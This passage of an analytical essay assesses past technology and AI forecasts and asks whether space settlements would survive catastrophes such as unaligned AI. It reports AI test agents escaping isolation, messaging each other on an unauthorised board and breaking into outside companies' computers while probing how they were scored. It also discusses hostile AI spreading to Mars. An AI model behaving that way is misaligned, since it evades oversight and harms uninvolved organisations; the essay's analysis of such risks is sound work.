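Nuclear power is harder to judge. Some critics of regulation say that fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped the United States from building reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already in financial trouble because borrowing had become more expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. By late 1975, electricity companies had deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects and cancelled nine. Hansen and Tickner also point to the cost of nuclear electricity and the problem of radioactive waste. These are good reasons to doubt that fear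 was the main cause, but Hansen and Tickner don't estimate how many people died because power companies burned coal instead.

Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths from air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, while nuclear power causes fewer than 0.1 deaths, including accidents. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause about 200 deaths a year. Using similar figures, Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that the reactors countries had built prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. To estimate the deaths caused by avoiding nuclear power, we also have to guess how many more reactors countries would have built without fear of it, and what fuel those reactors would have replaced.

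Germany allows a better estimate, because its government shut down working reactors in response to the 2011 Fukushima accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power stations to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and a 2019 version of their paper estimated that the added air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. That figure depends on how deadly they assume the pollution is, and it would have been lower if cleaner sources had replaced the reactors. For comparison, a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that radiation from Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it, although other estimates are much higher.

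The harm done by coal smoke was well known by 2011, so those deaths were predictable. Germany's decision therefore looks more like an ignored warning than a forecast error, though the warning was about coal rather than the nuclear power people feared.

### Why famous cases can't give a rate

In these cases, societies erred in both directions, and better forecasts alone wouldn't have prevented some of the worst harm. The cases can't show how often societies misjudge a technology, because writers chose them for being notorious.

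Looking only at the worst cases can make warnings seem more reliable than they were. Suppose that companies introduce 1,000 new chemicals, scientists raise the alarm about 100 of them, and 20 of those 100 turn out to be very harmful. Someone then writes a book about the 14 worst chemicals and finds that scientists had warned about every one. An official facing a new warning had only a 20% chance that it was sound, but readers of the book may conclude that warnings are reliable and that governments are foolish to ignore them. Acting on the warning might still have been wise if precautions were cheap, but the official's choice was much harder than the book makes it look. A book about the other 80 alarms could leave readers with the opposite impression.

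Neither book would include the harmless chemicals that nobody worried about, which make up most of the 1,000 in this example. People judged these correctly, so leaving them out makes misjudgement look more common than it is. However, some technologies may be doing harm that nobody has noticed yet, as CFCs were in 1960, which would make misjudgement look rarer than it is.

It helps to choose cases by whether people raised an alarm, not by the outcome. The sociologist Allan Mazur did this with 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had collected. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, explains that he used old cases because time and better knowledge have settled many of them. He looked for features, visible from the start, that distinguish true warnings from false ones. His approach can show how often public alarms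 prove correct, at least for that period. But it leaves out technologies that nobody argued about, so it can't show how often technologies cause harm without public alarm. Collections of forecasts recorded in advance avoid some of these problems because they include both failures and successes.

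## How accurate have forecasts of technology and AI been?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

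Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each item was very likely to happen, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of those opinions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, so they presumably put everything on the first list above 83%. Muehlhauser also considers a more lenient reading, on which "very likely" meant roughly 65 to 90%, but with 45 out of 100 correct, the forecasts were overconfident on that reading too.

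Kahn and Wiener expected too much change overall, because their wrong forecasts were of innovations that didn't arrive. About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against fewer than half in every other field. The economist John Kay pointed out that anyone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. But checking Kahn and Wiener's list of predicted innovations can't reveal important ones they didn't think of.

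### Other studies of old forecasts

Mullins (2018) took 761 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s, and could check 435 of them for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1970 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1991 and 2009. Fye and colleagues (2013) had used the same rule in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, an earlier study that Mullins also worked on.

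The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists then scored the predictions, giving partial credit to those that were partly right.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
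| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 long-term forecasts, 128 of them about technology | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
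| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies predicted for 2020 | A tested system, on sale or in trial use anywhere in the world | Average score of 0.76 out of 1 |

Much of the range in measured accuracy comes from how studies define success. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed somewhere by 2020, so a prediction could be decades too late and still count as fully correct. They also dropped statements too vague to assess, and rewrote "X may be possible if research goes well" as "X will be available". They acknowledge not counting important technologies that nobody had predicted, though failing to foresee these might be the most dangerous kind of mistake for an army.

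The choice of documents also affects the measured accuracy. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply for forecasts looking more than ten years ahead. Mullins applied the same rule to different documents and found success rates of 33 to 36%, whether a forecast looked ten years ahead or more than twenty. The rates were similar partly because the rule gives a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year window.

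In both studies, events happened earlier than forecast about as often as they happened later. This is limited evidence against a systematic error, because timing can be measured only for events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 236 had come true at some date, and the comparison excludes the other 187. Some of those were forecasts of population or income, which could have been too high or too low. But when a forecaster predicted a new machine that never appeared, they expected too much, and excluding such forecasts makes the errors look more balanced than they were.

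Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16%. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low rate may reflect that report rather than experts in general. One of its forecasts was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, which is such a weapon, dates from 1942. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an earlier analysis by Mullins, from 2012, also found that numerical trends were better than opinion for predicting when something would happen. Fye and colleagues add that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all.

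Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about other fields in several of these studies. In Kott and Perconti's sample, their average accuracy score was 0.87, against 0.65 for forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright suggests this is because computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that the trend would continue.

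### Vague forecasts and forgotten ones

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of this. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether that came true depends on what counts as reliable. Scorers can count vague forecasts like this one as correct, which makes forecasters look good, or exclude them, which leaves an unrepresentative sample.

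Past forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half their predictions right is overconfident if they were 90% sure of each, but well calibrated if they were 50% sure. There is also usually no baseline to compare their accuracy with. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing.

The forecasts people remember may not be representative. In 2014 newspapers celebrated predictions Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored them systematically. People have little reason to reprint a dull prediction that failed. When Dan Luu tried to score well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions*, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. Researchers also study documents that were prominent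 enough to survive, and we don't know whether obscure forecasters did better or worse.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) bears directly on Garrett's premise, which is about the effects of technology and not just its arrival. The study compared predictions made by Americans in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts were hardly more accurate than anyone else, and predictions about a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. For example, someone could have foreseen that most families would own a car without foreseeing the growth of suburbs.

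### The 2022 tournament

Some forecasts about AI come with dates, probabilities and a plan to check them, which the older collections mostly lack. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons. Others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or so. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

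Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
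| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely result is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but four together are stronger evidence. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all of them at about 1 in 32,000. They weren't independent, because the same general progress in AI drove them all. But however closely linked they were, the chance of all four can't exceed that of the least likely, which was 2.3%. For the experts, the same reasoning gives a range from about 0.2% to 8.6%. So the superforecasters' stated uncertainty covered the results poorly, and the experts' did somewhat better.

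The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. This resembles Kahn and Wiener's list, where the forecasts for computing held up much better than those for machinery.

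Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still wasn't more accurate than extending the trend. FRI notes that these rules had an advantage, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

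### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 it asked what the best AI score would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

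The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from a tiny test. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, though not all the same one, and together earlier systems had solved three. The number of problems that at least one AI system could solve therefore rose from three to five. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but by less than the headline result suggests.

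A survey in April and May 2026 used a different measure, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert forecast for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

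The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months, which would bring it to about six hours by December. As in the tournament, the experts would probably have been more accurate if they had extended the recent trend, though nobody can be sure that a trend will last.

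The panel's longer-term forecasts can't be checked yet. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defines AGI as AI that can outperform a professional who is better than about nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This wide range shows that the experts are very uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people.

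Predictions of what the panel will agree on are easy to mistake for predictions of what will happen. In an earlier survey, panellists predicted how their colleagues would later describe the pace of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) at first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of that progress. Readers noticed the mistake and FRI corrected it, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

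### Forecasters who expected more

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI could automate programming in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by about the end of that year. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the numerical ones had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the descriptive ones were on schedule. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months.

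So *AI 2027* overestimated the progress of the same technology that FRI's forecasters underestimated. The comparison is a little unfair, because its authors presented the scenario as one plausible path, and some of them thought that things would probably take longer. They also graded the scenario themselves, although anyone can repeat the grading. In late 2025 they moved their forecasts to later dates, and then moved them earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a slightly earlier date for an Automated Coder, their term for an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give it up.

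Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make them, have changed quickly. In 2020 its users' median date for the first general AI system was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, as Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported, and by July 2026 it had moved slightly later, to October 2032. Another question, about "weakly general" AI, had a median of August 2028. The first question also requires a machine that can assemble a model car from instructions, which helps explain its later date. Neither event has happened, so we can't score these forecasts. But the median for the first question moved by decades in four years, which means that either the earlier or the later forecast is badly wrong.

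In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By the end of the year, the AI systems had nearly caught up. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. The gap depends heavily on which AI forecasters are included, since all 274 together trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

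### Capability and usefulness

A system can do well on tests without changing much in the world. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and an investment may take years to pay off, but on this evidence Altman was right about adoption and too optimistic about how soon agents would make a material difference to companies.

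Software shows the gap most clearly because researchers can count its output. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly. One likely reason is that writing code is only part of the work. If a team writes code three times as fast but still needs the same time to decide what to build, test it and find customers, it won't release three times as many products. Another possible reason is that fewer people want the extra programs.

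Programmers can misjudge how AI tools affect even their own work. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks that 16 experienced programmers were doing for their own projects. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards still believed that they had been faster. The tools have improved since, and by early 2026 METR thought they probably did save time, but it could no longer measure this well, partly because many programmers didn't want to do tasks without AI.

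Other effects arrived faster than the people responsible had planned. According to the French technology site Clubic, Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had prepared for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but that in the first quarter they grew at a rate equivalent to eightyfold a year (roughly a tripling in three months). In March 2025 he had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, so his prediction was too early even for his own company. But that share had been in the low single digits at the start of 2025, so a prediction of little change would have been much less accurate.

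Elsewhere, AI adoption has grown steadily. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American businesses using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Forecasters have overestimated some of AI's effects, underestimated others and been about right on others.

### What developers expected of their own systems

In 2026, two of the leading AI companies misjudged what their own systems would do during safety tests, even though developers know their systems better than outside forecasters do. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI discovered four days later, according to its technical report, that its own agents were probably responsible.

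After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Researchers had known for years that AI systems exploit flaws in their scoring, so there had been warnings about this general kind of behaviour. The assumption that the agents would stay isolated was a forecast error.

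Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April. It had set up the tests incorrectly, an ordinary human mistake that might have had no consequences with a less capable system. Both companies later paused some of their work.

In both cases, the companies trusted their precautions too much, which is the direction of error Garrett predicts. The organisations that the agents broke into bore a risk they hadn't agreed to, while the developers gained the knowledge. But we can't tell from these reports how often developers misjudge their systems, because companies have little reason to publish every test in which the isolation worked.

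### Do the errors run in one direction?

Forecasts of technology have not consistently erred in one direction. Forecasters expected too much of nuclear explosives, hydrogen and carbon capture, and too little of AI on mathematics and programming tests. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted slower progress. The older studies suggest that forecasters may tend to expect too many new technologies, but those studies are bad at detecting technologies that nobody forecast.

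Within AI there is better evidence of a systematic error, at least among the experts FRI consulted. In September 2025, FRI published its finding that experts had underestimated AI. Anyone who raised the panel's programming forecast that winter would have been more accurate than the panel, and the same correction would have helped again with the time horizons in May. However, the results all come from one fast-moving field over about four years, and FRI had reason to highlight its most surprising ones. The panel is also adjusting, as its experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040 between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

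EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis, published in October in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of about a million forecasts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

Garrett's claim is about harm, so forecasts of capability are only indirect evidence for or against it. If AI becomes powerful sooner than planners expect, they may not have safeguards ready in time. But forecasters can underestimate a system's score on a mathematics test without underestimating the chance that it will kill people. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would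 cause a major harmful event by 2050.

A good forecasting record doesn't yet help us decide whom to believe about the largest risks. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. FRI found almost no link between how well participants had predicted the first 38 answers and how likely they thought such disasters were.

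## Which catastrophes would a space programme protect against?

Because forecasters disagree so widely about the largest risks, a society might want protection that works even when its forecasts are wrong. Garrett recommends settling other worlds. A space programme can prevent disasters on Earth, for example by pushing an asteroid off course, or it can keep some people alive elsewhere when a disaster happens anyway. Space agencies already do some preventive work. Keeping people alive elsewhere would take a self-sustaining settlement, which would survive indefinitely if supplies from Earth stopped, and nobody has come close to building one.

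### Preventing disasters on Earth

In the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to learn whether a collision could change its path. The target, Dimorphos, is harmless, measures about 160 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid. Before the collision on 26 September 2022, each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes. Afterwards it took about 33 minutes less, and NASA would have counted any change over 73 seconds as a success. Much of the push came from rock that the impact threw into space, which drove the asteroid the other way, as exhaust drives a rocket.

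The push changed Dimorphos's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. An asteroid orbiting the Sun that was given a similar push would drift from where it would otherwise have been by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. The factor of three arises because the push also changes how long each orbit takes. The asteroid would take about 25 years to drift by the radius of the Earth. A heavier spacecraft, or several of them, could move it that far sooner, but we would still need years of warning.

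Astronomers have a fairly good idea where the largest asteroids are. The Space Review's *Why you should care about life beyond Earth* reports that about 1,000 near-Earth objects are big enough to have global effects. Only four of them are heavy enough to cause a mass extinction, and none of those is on course to hit us. Astronomers know less about smaller asteroids. One 140 metres across could devastate a region, and in 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least that big by 2020. Astronomers have still found only about half of an estimated 25,000. NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat and can therefore find dark ones that other telescopes miss. As of February 2025, NASA planned to launch it no earlier than September 2027.

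Satellites also monitor dangers on Earth. Measurements from the ground revealed the ozone hole, and NASA's satellite data showed its extent. But warning systems can create dangers too. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether the alarm was real.

None of this work requires anyone to live in space, so its successes are not evidence for settlement.

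### The idea of a backup population

People imagined escaping a doomed Earth long before anyone could leave it. *Colonies in Space* (Heppenheimer, 1977) begins with the film *When Worlds Collide*, in which a spaceship saves a remnant of humanity from a planet that is about to hit ours. According to *Banquet Address* (Burrows, 2017), the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun hoped space exploration would prevent nuclear war in the same way he thought the Crusades had spared Europe much bloodshed, by sending its soldiers far away. This idea has little historical support, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads during their space race.

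Louis Halle, formerly of the US State Department, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980 that space colonies would protect humanity in a global nuclear war, because some people would be out of its reach. Michael Michaud, an American diplomat, urged haste because he worried that industrial nations might lose their nerve or give up on growth, leaving our descendants unable to choose to settle space (reprinted in Centauri Dreams' *A Thought for the Weekend*, 2004). Elon Musk has since built the rocket company SpaceX around the goal of protecting humanity by settling space. According to Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026), he believes catastrophes will no longer be frightening once we can live beyond Earth.

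Garrett extends the argument to AI. If AI destroyed the people on one planet, he writes, those on others might survive and could immediately learn from what went wrong. He also suggests that people could test and study advanced AI at remote outposts without putting everyone at risk.

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) lays out the reasoning behind all these versions. He argues that an event can end humanity only if it reaches every group of people, and groups on different worlds are less likely to suffer the same event, so spreading out makes extinction less likely. The argument is valid, but how much protection a settlement gives depends on the event. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event destroys both a system and its backup, as when a flood cuts off a hospital's mains electricity and also ruins the emergency generator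 in the basement. A settlement is likewise useful only against catastrophes that wouldn't destroy both it and the population on Earth.

### Five hazards

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The table lists five of his estimates and how a self-sufficient settlement on Mars would fare in each case.

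| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Would the settlement survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Probably, if the war stayed on Earth |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Probably, unless someone brought or made the germ there |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Probably not |

On these figures, a settlement protects most reliably against the least likely disasters. Ord puts the total risk from all hazards at 1 in 6, and AI makes up 60% of it. He offers the numbers as rough judgements that could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could put engineered pandemics above AI but would not change the ranking of the other three hazards. If AI is much less dangerous than Ord thinks, a settlement would protect against a larger share of the total risk, but that total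 would be smaller.

An asteroid strike or volcanic eruption on Earth couldn't hurt anyone on Mars, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth either. The Space Review puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone at 0.00014% over the next few thousand years, but this looks like the chance for a single year. Yellowstone had three such eruptions between 2.1 million and 640,000 years ago, an average of 730,000 years apart. That works out to a chance of about 0.00014% per year, or about 0.4% over 3,000 years. An eruption would bury the surrounding states in at least a metre of ash and disrupt the climate for years or decades. However, humans with stone tools survived a larger one at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago.

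The philosopher Ian Stoner makes a similar point about asteroids. He finds it hard to imagine an impact that would kill every human, since humans, unlike the dinosaurs, have ways to keep warm. Gottlieb (2019) answers in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* that the alternative to a space programme is a huge system of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, which makes the choice harder. But thousands of years seems far too long, because the cold and darkness after the impact that killed the dinosaurs probably lasted years or decades.

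Nuclear war would threaten the whole species only if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. The smoke wouldn't affect crops on Mars, and today's missiles can't reach the planet. Stoner objects that we would carry war with us wherever we went. Gottlieb correctly replies that a war on Earth need not break out on Mars too, but the first settlements would probably belong to countries on Earth and might be drawn into their conflicts. One of Garrett's two routes to disaster is a nuclear war that AI systems escalate, so a self-sustaining settlement could protect against part of what he fears.

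Distance would also give settlers on Mars time to respond to a pandemic on Earth. The journey takes about six months, so most infections would become apparent before a ship arrived, and the settlers could refuse to let it land. But an engineered virus might have a longer incubation period, and a malicious person on Mars could make the virus from its genetic sequence, which anyone could send by radio. Ord therefore counts disease among the risks that are somewhat more likely to strike one planet if they have struck another.

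### Would a hostile AI reach Mars?

Ord thinks that the risk from unaligned AI is almost completely correlated between planets, so if it struck one, it would probably strike them all. Distance protects people from blast, ash and germs, but software can travel by radio, which reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. Settlers there would depend on computers for their air and water, so an AI that took over those computers could kill them all.

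This matters for a dispute about how much it is worth spending to prevent extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that if extinction is very likely, preventing it is worth less than people assume. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. In his simplest model, the gain is one century however high the risk. Preventing extinction now would be worth far more if the risk later fell and stayed low. Advocates of space settlement hope that spreading out would achieve this, but Thorstad doubts it.

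One critic of Thorstad replies that a dangerous signal harms only people who receive it. Some groups would go to other worlds to get away from Earth, and some of those would refuse all contact, perhaps using their own AI to enforce the ban. Not every settlement would have to succeed. If 20 settlements each had an independent 10% chance of staying isolated and surviving, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did.

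But their chances wouldn't be independent, because a single hostile AI could attack all of them. It wouldn't need anyone to listen, since it could send spacecraft, and a probe launched with today's technology reached Pluto in under ten years. People in pressurised habitats would also be easier to kill than people on a planet with breathable air. The best counterargument is that an AI might not bother to attack a few thousand people on Mars, but such an AI might also ignore a few thousand on a remote island on Earth. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone here for the Earth's resources should expect it to want those of Mars in time.

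Isolation would also undermine Garrett's claim that settlers could learn from failures elsewhere. The settlers would need detailed information from Earth to find out why an AI had turned on its makers, and the channel that carried this information could also carry the AI. They could see through a telescope that Earth's cities had gone dark, but not why. They would also need to find this out before they built a similar system or installed a copy of the same one.

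Using other worlds as test sites has the same weakness. A test on Mars protects Earth only if the AI can't send messages out, but people on Earth would presumably want to receive the results. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's computers although their developers had meant to isolate them. A distant laboratory would give people on Earth more time to react to an attack by spacecraft, but very little time to react to one by radio. People living near the laboratory wouldn't have that extra time. The United States tested hydrogen bombs at Bikini because it was remote, and the people of Rongelap bore much of the risk. Test sites on other planets could create a similar conflict between the interests of people on Earth and those of people living nearby.

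### Could settlement make things worse?

Some critics think that expansion into space would add more danger than it removed. In a 2018 article, Phil Torres argued that settlers would develop into many species with different cultures, religions and politics. In his view, no government could police them over such distances, each group would fear attack by the others, and the result would be constant anxiety, war and enormous suffering.

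The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020). As Gottlieb summarises it, Deudney expects expansion within the solar system to create danger in six ways:

- It would create new opportunities for violent war.
- People who could steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it.
- Settlers might drop restrictions on dangerous technologies such as ASI.
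- It would make totalitarian rule easier.
- Groups of humans would become alien to one another, culturally or even biologically.
- It would lead to hazardous technologies that nobody has yet foreseen.

In 1994, Sagan and a fellow astronomer, Steven Ostro, warned about deliberate asteroid strikes. Gottlieb replies that defences spread across the solar system could reach natural threats sooner, so the total danger from asteroids might still fall. But if the natural risk of extinction is one in a million per century, defences would bring very little benefit, and even a slight chance of deliberate misuse would outweigh it. However, asteroids would make poor weapons for some time. By the calculation above, a push like DART's would take decades to have much effect, and the intended victims could see the asteroid coming and push it back.

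Gottlieb finds it odd that Deudney chose ASI as his example of a technology that settlers might stop restricting. He says settlers should know better than to do that, since distance wouldn't protect them from ASI. His argument assumes that they would judge the danger correctly, but Garrett's proposal to test AI on other worlds suggests that thoughtful people might not. Still, if ASI arrives before there are any large settlements, as Gottlieb expects, looser rules in space will make little difference to whether someone builds it.

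Milan Ćirković, who also worked on the anthropic shadow, replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He objects that Torres treats very different projects as one. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours but would take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. He thinks government could plausibly break down in a galactic civilisation, but sees no reason to expect a colony on Mars to produce new species and deadly conflict. An estimate by Kevin Kohler, which Gottlieb cites, supports Ćirković. Based on past empires, Kohler suggested that a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months to arrive. Messages reach Mars well within that limit, but would take more than four years to reach the nearest star.

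Ćirković also rejects Torres's suggestion that future weapons could destroy whole galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as is contained in the mass of more than 3,000 suns. It would also take at least ten million years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

His other main argument is less convincing. He says aggression is a product of natural selection, so beings who had moved beyond biology would probably have left it behind. But rivals don't need inherited aggression to endanger each other. The two AI developers in the earlier example raised the risk of extinction for everyone simply because both wanted to finish first. Ćirković accepts that conflicting goals could cause wars and says Torres has to show that they would cause many, but neither can show much about beings who don't exist yet. The people in a first settlement on Mars would be ordinary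 humans within easy reach of Earth's governments, so this dispute is less relevant to them than whether the settlement could survive at all.

### How long would it take?

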